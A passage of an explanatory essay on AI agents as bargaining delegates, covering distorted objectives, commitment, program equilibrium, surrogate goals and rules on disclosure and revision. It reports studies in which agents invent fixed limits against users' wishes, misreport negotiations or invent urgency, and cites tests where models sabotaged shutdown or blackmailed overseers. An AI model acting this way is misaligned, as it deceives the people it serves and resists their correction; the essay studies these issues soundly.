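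Liang and Xu set one side's stated patience at 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9 while keeping the other side's at 0.9. They calculated what the principal would earn given her true patience. The table shows how many of the nine models did best, on average, with each kind of report.

| True patience | Role | Understating is best | The truth is best | Overstating is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Seller | 0 | 9 | not tested |
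| 0.9 | Buyer | 5 | 4 | not tested |
| 0.7 | Seller | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The results for sellers fit the theory. Sellers with a true patience of 0.9 did best by reporting it truthfully, since every available lie made them look less patient. When their true patience was 0.7, most did better by exaggerating it.

The results for buyers don't fit the theory, which implies that they should tell their agents the truth. With a true patience of 0.9, five of the nine models earned their principals more when the prompt understated the buyer's patience. Reporting 0.7 raised earnings by 278 with GPT-4o-mini and 234 with GPT-5-mini, in negotiations where the total gains average about 1,560 if demand is normally distributed. A buyer would have had to test her own model to find out whether understating her patience would help.

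These gains are probably overestimated. Averaged over models and conditions, the best report beat the truthful report by 75 for buyers and 18 for sellers when true patience was 0.9. But Liang and Xu ran only 15 negotiations for each combination of settings and picked the best of three reports after seeing the results, so the gain could never be negative and luck could only increase it.

The experiment shows that AI agents act on a stated patience and that AI rivals respond to it. Stated patience accounted for 90% of the variation that the design could explain in how the sides shared the gains. But the researchers chose the patience numbers, so the experiment is not evidence that people would distort them. The rival's agent also received the false number as a fact in its prompt. A real rival would have to learn of the number and then decide whether to believe it, and Liang and Xu did not test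 what happens when patience is undisclosed.

They also changed only one side's report at a time and left the case where both principals choose their reports to future work. If both exaggerated, both might lose from delay. Agents in Rubinstein's model settle immediately, but the AI agents took an average of 3.4 rounds when the value in both prompts was 0.9, compared with 2.6 when the buyer's was 0.4. Liang and Xu point out that a round between AI agents takes only seconds, so the harm from delay may depend more on how long people take to approve a deal.

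### Can a language model hold a line?

To serve as a commitment, an agent has to refuse deals that its user would accept. Most of the models in Dube's auction test could pursue a distorted objective accurately, but the task took only a single calculation. In a negotiation, a model also has to stick to the objective while somebody argues with it.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People given the same task typically settled at $230,000, but GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000. Several of the models, when selling, often revealed their minimum early, against their instructions.

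The researchers then varied what the prompts said about how much time each side had and its alternatives to a deal. Good alternatives should make an agent hold out for more, as a high d does in the splitting example. When the prompts also described the house, GPT-4.1-mini reached a median price of $232,500 whether the seller's position was strong or weak. GPT-4o-mini stayed at $225,000 in all six combinations. A seller would have gained nothing by exaggerating her alternatives to either model.

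Users have another reason to lie to an agent if it reveals their limits. If the seller had told such an agent that her minimum was $230,000, it would have revealed that figure. Newer models can have the same weakness. In *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. A tenant who expected this would do well to understate her budget to the agent. Huang and colleagues also trained small models to protect such information, which reduced leakage in a single reply by 31 to 44 percentage points. Better training would make it safer for users to tell agents their real limits.

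Agents' objectives may also affect a deal less than the first price proposed. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. Each agent's prompt gave it private weights for how much each term mattered. The final agreements depended much more on the first proposed price than on these weights. When only the seller's agent knew the buyer's priorities, it mostly accommodated them, and the seller ended up worse off than when neither agent knew the other's priorities.

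Cosentino and colleagues used Qwen3-235B and repeated the tests with DeepSeek-R1. With such models, a principal might gain little by distorting the weights in her agent's objective and more by telling it what price to open with. An agent that is easily led by the other side's opening offer is bad at sticking to a position, but a tough opening also works best against such an agent.

More capable models are better at refusing bad deals. Liang and Xu instructed all their agents to reject contracts that would lose money. The weakest model from each company, including GPT-4o-mini, accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations on average. The middle tier did so in 0.6% and the best models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) in none. This casts doubt on Shah and colleagues' conclusion, based on four small models, that better models do not negotiate better.

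But rejecting a contract that loses money is in the user's interest, whereas keeping a commitment means refusing deals that would benefit her. Some models may need help to do that. Many companies already run automated negotiations through rules and approval steps, which Liang and Xu deliberately left out of their study. Software that blocked every deal below a set limit would enforce that limit even if the model agreed to a worse deal. Liang and Xu suggest that such checks might work as credible commitments, but they haven't tested this.

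### Agents that invent their own commitments

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In 11,200 runs of seven bargaining games, they compared agents that had only a description of their user's preferences with agents that could consult a user, played by another AI model, during the negotiation. This simulated user had to approve the final deal.

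Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. They conceded in smaller steps and made 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9. They also presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.4% of runs, compared with 2.9% for agents without a user. One user described a price as a strong target but not a hard minimum, and asked the agent not to invent a stricter limit. The agent still told the other side that the target was "non-negotiable".

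The tactic resembles one Schelling described, but here the agent used it without its user's consent and had nothing to back it up. It also hardly worked. Its correlation with the agent's earnings was only 0.08, compared with 0.39 for how extreme the agent's opening offer was. The gain in earnings depended mostly on what the user told the agent. The gain disappeared when the user answered every question with a neutral message such as "I'll leave it to you", and was 7.0% when the user gave real answers only before the negotiation began.

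The gains came mainly in games where players bargained over little more than a price or a share of a sum. In the two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where both sides can gain by trading away goods they value less, having a user made no significant difference.

Some agents also misled the users they worked for. In 14.3% of runs with a user, the agent misreported the negotiation, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or pressed the user with made-up urgency. The rate varied from 1.6% for the larger GPT-5.6 model that Pan and colleagues tested to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. One agent urged its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller would not go lower, although the seller had never said so. A user who relies on such reports to decide whether to hold out may give in unnecessarily.

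Developers might train agents out of these habits. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) defines a loyal agent partly as one that holds its principal's stated positions under pressure. Training an agent to do this would also make delegating to it a firmer commitment.

Li and Shi have in mind agents that deal with people, such as Pine AI, which handles phone disputes over bills and subscriptions. There is the least evidence about agents of this kind. As part of Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, 259 people negotiated with the agents 1,550 times. People's ratings of a negotiation correlated fairly well with those of AI agents (0.54), so people may well like warm agents too. But they won't necessarily concede to an agent they like, and an agent that never gives way could meet the same resistance as the aggressive managers in the Berlin experiment.

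## Can the freedom to choose an agent's objective lead to cooperation instead?

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a principal gains nothing by altering only her own delegate's objective. If both principals alter their delegates' objectives, both can gain, as Kolumbus and Nisan's users did in one game by lying to their agents. More generally, Fershtman and colleagues prove that when everyone can see the contracts, any Pareto-optimal outcome can become the delegation game's only subgame perfect equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change could help one principal without hurting another, and an equilibrium is subgame perfect if the delegates would play a Nash equilibrium whatever contracts the principals chose.

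Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, describe the result more narrowly, as covering outcomes that don't involve randomising and that both principals prefer to some equilibrium of the original game. The second condition makes sense in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a principal whose delegate always let the other side cheat would rather send one that cheated back.

### Contracts that remove the temptation to cheat

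Suppose both principals get 3 if their delegates cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one delegate cheats, his principal gets 4 and the other principal gets 1. Each principal publishes a contract that pays her delegate a fixed fee if she gets at least 3, and nothing otherwise.

Cheating a cooperative rival would raise her payoff from 3 to 4, but the delegate earns the same fee either way, so he has no reason to do it. If the rival sends a faithful delegate, who always cheats, her delegate can't earn the fee. He may as well cheat too, and then the rival gets only 2. The principals' choice of contract therefore looks like this:

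| | Rival's delegate is faithful | Rival's delegate has the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Your delegate is faithful** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Your delegate has the target** | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

You never lose by offering the target contract, and you gain if your rival offers it too. But this depends on your indifferent delegate always making the right choice. If he cooperated with your rival's faithful delegate, your payoff would be 1.

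You could try to fix this by paying your delegate 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both cheat, and nothing otherwise, so that he strictly prefers to do whatever the other delegate does. A rival can exploit this by paying her delegate 1 for cheating a cooperator and 9 for cooperating with a cheater. In the only equilibrium, your delegate cooperates 90% of the time and hers only a third of the time, so she averages 3.47 and you average 1.77. To be safe against every such contract, your delegate would have to respond to the contract itself, as well as to what he expects her delegate to do.

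Owners of competing firms can also use contracts to cooperate. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* studies two firms that choose quantities, whose owners can see each other's contracts and renegotiate them before the final versions become common knowledge. The owners can then agree on any profits at least as high as in the ordinary delegation equilibrium, which is the outcome if they don't agree. In the earlier example, each owner's profit can be anything from 1/50 to 1/32. At the top of that range, buyers pay a price of 3/4 instead of 3/5.

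### Programs that read each other

A computer program can read the text of another program. Tennenholtz (2004) uses this in *Program Equilibrium* to get cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma that is played only once. Each player submits a program, and the programs can compare their texts before they choose. Both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise.

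Two copies of the program detect that they match and cooperate, so each player gets 3. A player who submits any other program gets at most 2, because the opponent's program then cheats. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) traces the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard and credits Tennenholtz with formalising it.

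Unlike Ao and Wu's agent, which can only cooperate, Tennenholtz's program protects its user from cheats. But it is brittle, because one extra space in the other program's text would make it cheat. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that also works with programs that are not exact copies of it. With a small probability, say 1%, it cooperates. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. When it meets a copy of itself, each simulation starts another, but the chain ends after about 100 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it. Someone who always cheats against this program gets only 2.02 on average.

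In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use mathematical logic to let programs reason about what each other's source code will do.

In an example from Kalai and colleagues, each spouse in a divorce can hire either a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, their lawyers cooperate. This works only if the lawyers know each other's type.

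Faithful delegates can also cooperate if they can sign binding contracts with each other. If a delegate who cheats a cooperator must pay the other side 2, cheating a cooperator earns 2 instead of 4, and being cheated earns 3 instead of 1. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other side does. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games of this kind. The models consistently failed to cooperate without a remedy. Of the four remedies tested, the most effective were contracts for payments between players and mediators who act for anyone willing to delegate to them. The models mostly justified their choices by self-interest, so they did not need kinder objectives to cooperate.

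### Why the same commitments allow bad outcomes

A folk theorem says that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. The name comes from repeated games, where many theorists knew the result before anyone published it. The theorem says that an equilibrium can produce any average payoffs possible in the game, as long as each player gets at least her threat point, which is the lowest payoff the other player can hold her to.

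Tennenholtz proves a version of this for programs that randomise independently. Kalai and colleagues prove a fuller version for two players, in which commitments are voluntary and the players can randomise together. Randomising together helps when two people want something that only one can have. Suppose a player who fights for it gets 10 if the other gives way, both get 2 if both fight, and a player who gives way gets nothing. If each randomises independently with the same odds, they can average at most 3.125 each. If they toss a fair coin to decide who gives way, they average 5 each.

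They can toss the coin without a trusted person. Each submits a sealed envelope containing 1 or 2, along with a commitment that one of them wins if the numbers match and the other wins if they don't. Anyone who picks a number at random has an even chance of winning, whatever the other does.

But the theorem supports bad agreements just as well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two programs could implement an agreement in which yours always cooperates while your rival's cheats two times in five. You would average 2.2 and your rival 3.4. You wouldn't withdraw, because the other program would then always cheat and leave you with 2.

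Some equilibria are bad for both players. In Chicken, the threat point is 1, because a driver can always swerve. Suppose two programs use a joint lottery that makes them crash three times in five and both swerve otherwise. Each driver averages 1.2, compared with 2 for faithful delegates. A driver who withdrew would get only 1, because the other program would then always go straight. Nobody would design this agreement on purpose, but it is an equilibrium and so is consistent with the theorem.

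Players therefore have to agree on which equilibrium to play. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think some informal conversation would usually be enough. That seems right when one contract is better for both parties, but if each contract favours a different side, the conversation becomes another negotiation. In a preliminary draft, *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) proves that a suitable commitment protocol can always achieve a Pareto-optimal outcome. But that outcome can still be very unequal, and somebody has to choose the protocol.

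### Making conflict harmless without changing who wins

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, ask what principals can do if they trust their delegates to bargain but can't predict how the bargaining will go. In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. A country with an army can invade one without, so by default both raise armies, and if both also demand the desert, they go to war. If neither had an army, conflicting demands would lead only to a harmless dispute.

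The countries can both tell their delegates to raise no army and to treat the dispute as if it were as bad as war:

| | True payoffs with armies | True payoffs without armies | Payoffs the delegates pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only one demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same payoffs as they would have with armies, so they should make the same demands. When they would have gone to war, their countries now have a dispute and get 1 each instead of −3. Every other outcome is unchanged. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, because no principal can end up worse off, however the delegates would have played. In the equilibrium where both countries randomise in the same way, each demands the desert one time in four, and each country's average payoff rises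 from 0.75 to 1.

The plan works only if the delegates have false payoffs. Without armies, delegates with their countries' true payoffs would both always demand the desert, because they would have no reason to fear a dispute. Each country would get 1, so a country that expected its rival to give way, leaving it with 2, would reject the plan.

Each country makes its instructions conditional on the other country giving matching ones. If the other country doesn't, the delegate raises an army and demands the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that conditional instructions like these can make any safe Pareto improvement a program equilibrium, as long as the default gives each player at least her threat point.

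They also make two assumptions about the delegates:

- Delegates never choose a dominated option, and removing such options doesn't change how they play.
- Delegates play two games with the same structure in the same way, whatever the options are called.

They acknowledge that the second assumption can fail, since Schelling showed that labels and context help people coordinate. The assumption may also be a strong one for language models. A model that mostly ignores the weights in its prompt, like those in Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, might not avoid a dispute just because the prompt describes it as being as bad as war.

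A principal can also use this idea against threats by giving her agent what Tobias Baumann called a surrogate goal in 2017. Suppose an extortionist threatens to destroy a shop's stock, worth 100, unless the shop's agent pays him 40. The owner gives the agent the added goal of protecting a worthless vase as if it too were worth 100. The extortionist can now threaten the vase instead and is just as likely to be paid, but if the agent refuses, the shop loses only the vase.

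*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) points out that, unlike a commitment never to give in, a surrogate goal doesn't harm the other side. The agent also responds to threats against the stock exactly as before, in case the extortionist ignores the vase. But the surrogate goal works only if he believes that the agent cares about the vase. The owner herself doesn't care about it, so once he threatens it, she would like to tell the agent to stop caring too.

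### Does cheaper conflict lead to tougher demands?

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that keep their original demands but renegotiate if the result would be wasteful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, these programs can protect each side from doing worse than if it had fully conceded to the other.

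In the example of splitting 100, suppose both delegates demand 60. Conceding would give either side 40, so the programs could agree that each side gets 40 and the remaining 20 is wasted. The waste is needed because if a clash gave each side more than conceding, neither would concede.

For any given pair of demands, this fallback can only help. But principals who know about it may choose different demands. Suppose, as before, that each can demand 40 or 60:

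| | Rival demands 40 | Rival demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **You demand 40** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **You demand 60** | 60, 40 | 40, 40 |

Demanding 60 is now never worse than demanding 40, and it is better against a rival who demands 40. If both principals therefore demand 60, each gets 40. In the randomised equilibrium without the fallback, each demands 60 one time in five and averages 48. A smaller fallback of 20 each also leaves them worse off than no fallback, with each demanding 60 one time in three and averaging 46.7.

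The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this a moral hazard, like that of an insured person who takes less care. It distinguishes two conditions that a principal might want the other side to meet. Under the first, the other side's demand doesn't depend on whether she accepts the fallback. Under the second, which the Center calls foreknowledge independence, the other side demands only what it would have demanded if it had known she would refuse. For example, a rival who demands 60 whether or not she accepts, but would have demanded 40 if it had known she would refuse, meets the first condition and fails the second. DiGiovanni and colleagues use the first condition, along with assumptions about what each side believes, to prove that each side would choose to take part. The Center says it is still an open question whether the second is necessary.

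The problem does not arise in the desert example if the delegates set the demands, because they still fear a dispute as much as a war. If the governments set the demands themselves, knowing that a dispute is harmless, both will ask for more.

### What cooperation needs that toughness does not

Cooperative commitments, like tough ones, depend on objectives that others can see and that principals can't easily change. If you could publish a target contract and then secretly tell your delegate to cheat, you would get a payoff of 4 instead of 3. A rival who expected this would cheat too. Katz's argument about secret contracts therefore applies to helpful distortions as well as harmful ones.

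A delegate that always goes straight in Chicken only has to be visible to the other driver, but Tennenholtz's program also has to read the other player's program. Otherwise it could only cooperate with everyone or with no one. So if a user's agent can prove its own rules but can't check anyone else's, the user can commit to being tough but not to cooperating only with agents that also cooperate.

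Some cooperative commitments require only one owner to change her agent's instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a robot that has an incentive to steal from a shared resource, which a second robot guards at some loss to its own payoff. The first robot's owner can forbid theft and adjust the robot's payoffs so that both robots otherwise choose as before. The second robot then has no reason to guard the resource, and both owners gain.

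Sauerberg and Oesterheld (*Promises Made, Promises Kept*, 2025) study promises that others can check by watching what happens, such as a promise not to use certain options. In the desert, each country could see whether the other had raised an army, but it would be harder to tell whether the other's delegate really feared a dispute.

### The race to commit first

Program equilibrium assumes that the players submit their programs at the same time and that each program can respond to the other. In practice, one principal may be able to commit before the other is ready.

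Suppose two principals expect to sign a conditional agreement tomorrow that gives each of them 50. Today, each can irrevocably order her delegate to demand 60. If only one does, she gets 60 and her rival gets 40. If both do, each gets nothing. Committing today is therefore the better choice for a principal who thinks there is less than a one in five chance that her rival will do the same. The prospect of a fair agreement tomorrow doesn't remove the temptation, because 60 is more than 50.

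The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something. If neither can quickly verify what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before finding out, like Schelling's buyer and seller whose letters crossed in the post. Faster verification would make this less likely, but whoever moved first would still gain an advantage.

Each system could instead promise to withdraw its demand if the other makes an incompatible one. The Center doubts that this would reliably help, because a rival that knew about the promise could make a high demand and wait for the withdrawal. Each system might therefore prefer a demand it can't withdraw.

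A principal who can move first could also offer a conditional deal, such as an equal split if her rival accepts and a demand for 60 if he doesn't. If he sees the offer in time, he will accept. But she would get 50 from the deal and 60 by simply demanding it, so she needs some other reason to make the offer, such as the risk that he is about to commit too.

Order also matters for surrogate goals, which the Center suggests may work only if a principal adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, since otherwise the demands may come from someone who has nothing to fear from the new threats. A principal who rushes to commit to a tough demand may therefore lose the chance to make conflict harmless later.

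## Should an AI agent's instructions be public, private or open to revision?

Tough and cooperative commitments both work only if the other side can learn the agent's objective and the principal can't easily change it. A rule that affects either condition will therefore change what users gain by distorting their AI agents' objectives, even if the rule was meant to prevent fraud or accidents.

Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider strategic delegation in *An Economy of AI Agents*. Drawing on Schelling, they note that a principal often wants a bargaining agent who is less desperate for a deal than she is. With human agents, she is limited to the preferences she can find or pay for, but she can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely. They suggest modelling this as a "preference selection game", another name for the delegation game, and warn that it could become a race to the bottom that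 destroys the gains from a deal. The other proposals in this section mostly address different problems, so applying them to distorted objectives is an inference.

### Keeping instructions confidential

Katz argued that rivals can't respond to an agent's instructions if they can't see them. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) is concerned instead with AI agents that fail their users. He draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, and discusses a duty of confidentiality that would forbid an agent to disclose information against its user's interests. But a user who has told her agent to refuse anything below 40 wants the other side to know, so this duty wouldn't stop the agent from telling them.

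A rule would remove the advantage only if it stopped her from proving what the instructions are. The company that runs the agent could enforce this by never confirming a prompt to outsiders. She could still claim that her agent won't go below 40, but anyone could claim that, whatever their agent's instructions were. She could restore the commitment by running the agent on a system that an independent auditor inspects, or by making a bet like that of Schelling's house buyer.

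Merely allowing users to keep instructions private achieves much less. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, mentions "unravelling" arguments, in which people reveal private information because others draw conclusions from silence. Suppose sellers' agents are equally likely to refuse anything below 0, 20 or 40 when splitting 100 with a faithful agent, and buyers treat an agent with unknown instructions as average. Sellers whose agents refuse anything below 40 then gain by revealing their instructions, which lowers the average among the rest and gives those with a minimum of 20 a reason to reveal theirs too.

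1. A seller who reveals nothing gets 60, as if her agent's minimum were 20.
2. Sellers with a minimum of 40 prove it and get 70.
3. The average minimum among the rest falls to 10, so silence now earns only 55.
4. Sellers with a minimum of 20 prove it and get 60.
5. Only sellers with no minimum stay silent, and buyers can infer this.

Preventing all proof would also block some deals that true information could save, though. Suppose a buyer can make one final offer for something worth 100 to her. Half the time the seller has another offer of 60, and otherwise he has none. If she can't tell which is the case, she does best to offer almost nothing. He accepts only when he has no other offer, so she averages about 50, while an offer of 60 would leave her 40. When he has the other offer but can't prove it, they miss a sale that would have left them 40 better off between them.

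| What the seller can prove | Buyer's average | Seller's average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 30 |
| Whether he has another offer | 70 | 30 |
| His agent's instructions | 1 | 99 |

In the last row, the seller tells his agent to refuse anything below 99 whether or not he has another offer. Real sellers might ask for less, as the responders in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment did. Still, the example suggests that a platform should help people prove facts about their circumstances, such as a rival offer, but should not certify what they told their agents.

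Such a policy would also block cooperation between agents that need to read each other's instructions, like Tennenholtz's programs. A platform could make an exception for instructions to cooperate with anyone who does the same, but it would have to distinguish these from instructions to cooperate only in return for most of the gains.

### Publishing and certifying instructions

Publishing an agent's instructions meets the first condition for commitment, that rivals can see its objective, and doesn't remove the second. The 2006 pay-disclosure rule seems to have made sales-based pay visible to rivals in the same way.

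Current proposals for AI agents focus on who or what the agent is. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests identifiers that show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and which one. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) would include the agent's owner or controller, its creation and last update dates, its software version, and a code calculated from the model's parameters. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that agents from the same release can share that code and version number. A buyer who sees them learns which model he faces, but thousands of other people may be using that model with different prompts.

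Identifiers could come to reveal more than this. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that the other parties to a transaction could demand further information, such as certification, and that those who deal only with agents could insist on an identifier. The aim is to make agents reliable and to trace the harm they cause. However, a certificate that an agent will follow its published instructions would also help a user make a threat believable. A thief could steal a tough agent's identifier and exploit its reputation without being committed to anything.

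Kolt cites several articles of the EU's AI Act that could require companies to disclose more about their models. These articles mainly require providers to keep records for regulators, inform the businesses that use their systems, and make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine. They don't require a user to show the other side her agent's prompt, and neither does the law of agency. An agent has to keep its principal informed and deal honestly with others, so it may withhold its minimum price but shouldn't lie about it.

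When competitors can see the distortions in each other's instructions, prices fall if firms compete on quantity and rise if they compete on price, so whether the public gains from publication depends on the market. Where firms compete on price, a competition authority would want to read the instructions itself but keep them from competitors.

### Accountability without telling the rival

Holding someone responsible for an agent's actions doesn't require showing its instructions to the people it bargains with. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents in an OpenAI evaluation. Hugging Face could see the attack, but the traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. The companies made the connection only after each had begun its own investigation. The proposed remedy is a protocol that lets an affected party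 ask the agent's vendor to trace an action, without requiring agents to always disclose their operators.

Kolt reviews proposals for logging what agents do and giving outside auditors access to the underlying models. If investigators see this evidence only after something has gone wrong and keep it private, it can't help a user influence a rival beforehand.

Investigators could still restore the commitment by accident if they checked what users had said about their agents. Suppose an auditor always catches a seller who falsely claims that her agent will refuse anything below 40, and fines her 25. If the buyer believed her, she would get 70 instead of 50, but the fine exceeds this gain of 20. Buyers can therefore believe any seller who makes the claim, so sellers give their agents a real minimum of 40 and get 70. Without the fine, buyers would have no reason to believe the claim, and sellers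 would get 50.

An auditor could avoid this by checking only whether an agent broke the law, without confirming what its instructions were. But users could then lie about their agents' limits without being punished, much as people already do when they haggle.

### Approving deals and approving refusals

Requiring a person's approval can make an agent's decisions less final, which weakens the second condition for commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions to AI agents. It recommends keeping humans involved in high-stakes decisions and limiting the kinds of commitments agents can make. It treats AI agents as commitment devices, but it discusses giving them objectives that differ from their principals' only for mutual gains like those in Oesterheld and Conitzer's desert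 example.

The effect of an approval rule depends on which decisions need approval. If a user has to approve each deal, she can reject terms that her agent accepted. But if the agent turns down an offer of 30 because its minimum is 40, there is no deal for her to approve. If the agent has to consult her before refusing an offer or carrying out a threat, she will take the 30, and a rival who knows this can ignore the minimum.

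| | User must approve deals and cooperation | User must approve refusals and threats |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent with a minimum of 40** | The commitment survives | She overrules the agent, so the commitment fails |
| **Agent that only cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma** | She can cheat at the last moment, so the commitment fails | The commitment survives |

Having users approve deals is the more familiar safeguard, and it protects them from agents that make bad purchases. But it leaves tough commitments in place and undermines cooperative ones. To discourage tough objectives, a platform would need to refer an agent's refusals back to the user, for example by notifying her of a rejected offer and keeping it open for a day.

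She could get around this by ignoring the notification, which would make her as hard to reach as the board in Schelling's example. She could also have someone tougher than herself approve refusals, and that person would then be the delegate with distorted objectives.

A person with the power to intervene might not use it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes how an American missile defence system shot down a British plane during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing both crew members. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. If people nearly always accept what an agent decides, rivals may reasonably treat its decisions as final.

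Legal duties to keep a human in control apply mainly to high-stakes uses. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites American legislation, introduced in 2023, that would require human oversight of nuclear strategy decisions. Such a rule makes the threat of automatic retaliation less credible but gives people a chance to catch a false alarm. The EU's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to build them so that a person can override or stop them. An agent that haggles over prices would not normally count as high-risk.

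### A right to change the agent's objective

Since users can usually rewrite an AI agent's prompt, a legal right to do so would matter only if they couldn't give it up. Otherwise a user who wanted to commit to her instructions would sign the right away, or use a service that locked the instructions until the negotiation was over.

American law already has such a right for human agents. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law, which Kolt relies on, a principal can generally revoke an agent's authority even if she agreed not to, though she may have to pay damages. Kolt uses these rules as a guide to governing AI agents but doesn't claim that they apply directly to software. Lawmakers could create an equivalent for AI agents by requiring providers to let users edit their agents' instructions at any time, and courts could refuse to enforce users' promises not to edit them.

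Damages could restore the commitment, however. If a user has to pay 40 to change her agent's instructions, she gains nothing by changing them to accept an offer below 40, so a minimum of 40 is credible again. The right to change instructions therefore removes the advantage of a distorted objective only if it costs little to use.

Rivals also have to know that she has the right to change her agent's instructions. If they wrongly believe the instructions are fixed, she can win the concessions a tough agent gets and still relent if the bluff fails. An agent's identifier could prevent this by stating that the user can change its instructions at any time. But if the date of the last update also covered the prompt, she could point to a year without changes as a sign that she was unlikely to make any now.

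A right to revise instructions, like a right to approve deals, also weakens helpful commitments, such as the shop owner's surrogate goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests agents that can renegotiate commitments fairly and openly when circumstances change. If changing a commitment required the other side's consent, a user couldn't quietly abandon an agreement to cooperate, but she could still soften a threat, because the other side would gladly agree.

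All of this assumes that an agent will let its user change its objective. Hadfield and Koh ask whether AI agents will allow this, and cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people who it believed were trying to shut it down. AI safety researchers want to eliminate such behaviour. But a user with a strategic motive might prefer an agent she can't redirect, because it is a stronger commitment. A developer that made all its agents easy to correct would deny some customers a feature they would pay for.

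### When agents meet again

Confidential instructions and a right to revise them work best when rivals have no other evidence about an agent. Rivals that meet the agent repeatedly can learn from its behaviour, as Kolumbus and Nisan's learning agents did without seeing what their competitors' users had reported.

Identifiers could let even rivals who have never met an agent learn from its record. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that identifiers could link an agent's activity with one business to its activity with another, which the access tokens websites use today can't do. Suppose a seller meets a different buyer every week and gets 50 from each with a faithful agent. She tells the agent to insist on 70, and the first five buyers refuse, which costs her 250. If later buyers can see this record and give in, she gains an extra 20 on each deal and recovers her loss after 13 deals. If they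 can't see the record, each new buyer is as sceptical as the first, and she never recovers the loss.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* favours unique identifiers because they would let people build reputations for being trustworthy, which may make riskier commitment devices unnecessary. It acknowledges that someone could also build a reputation for carrying out threats that harm her too, but notes that she would have to bear that harm and escape punishment later. Buyers who had other sellers could punish the tough seller by avoiding her. If they had no other seller, 13 weeks would be a short wait, and an agent that made several deals a day would recover the cost within a week.

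The incentive is weaker if an identifier shows only which model an agent uses, because all the model's users then share its reputation. A seller who refused five deals would bear the whole loss but share the benefit with thousands of others.

Some users won't want a record at all. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, list hiding one's identity as one reason to use an agent. They also expect AI agents to make it much cheaper to verify identities and enforce commitments, which would make new kinds of market practical. Cheaper enforcement would help users commit to threats as well as promises. A platform could make tough reputations less effective by letting users discard an identifier and start again, but this would also let users who had cheated people escape their records.

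## Can platforms, developers or law limit the objectives an agent may be given?

Rules on disclosure or revision affect whether rivals believe an agent has a given objective, while limits stop the principal from choosing some objectives or make them more expensive. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, argue for limits on how people design AI agents. They treat design as a game in which each person deploying an agent chooses a language model, a prompt and a set of tools.

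### Banning a tool

In their example, two parties bargain over a contract through AI agents. Each can use an expensive language model or a cheap one, and player 2 can also give her agent a tool that looks up market prices. Expensive models increase the gains from a deal. The tool does too, but it also shifts bargaining power to player 2. After subtracting the cost of each design, the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first:

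| | Player 1 uses expensive | Player 1 uses cheap |
|---|---|---|
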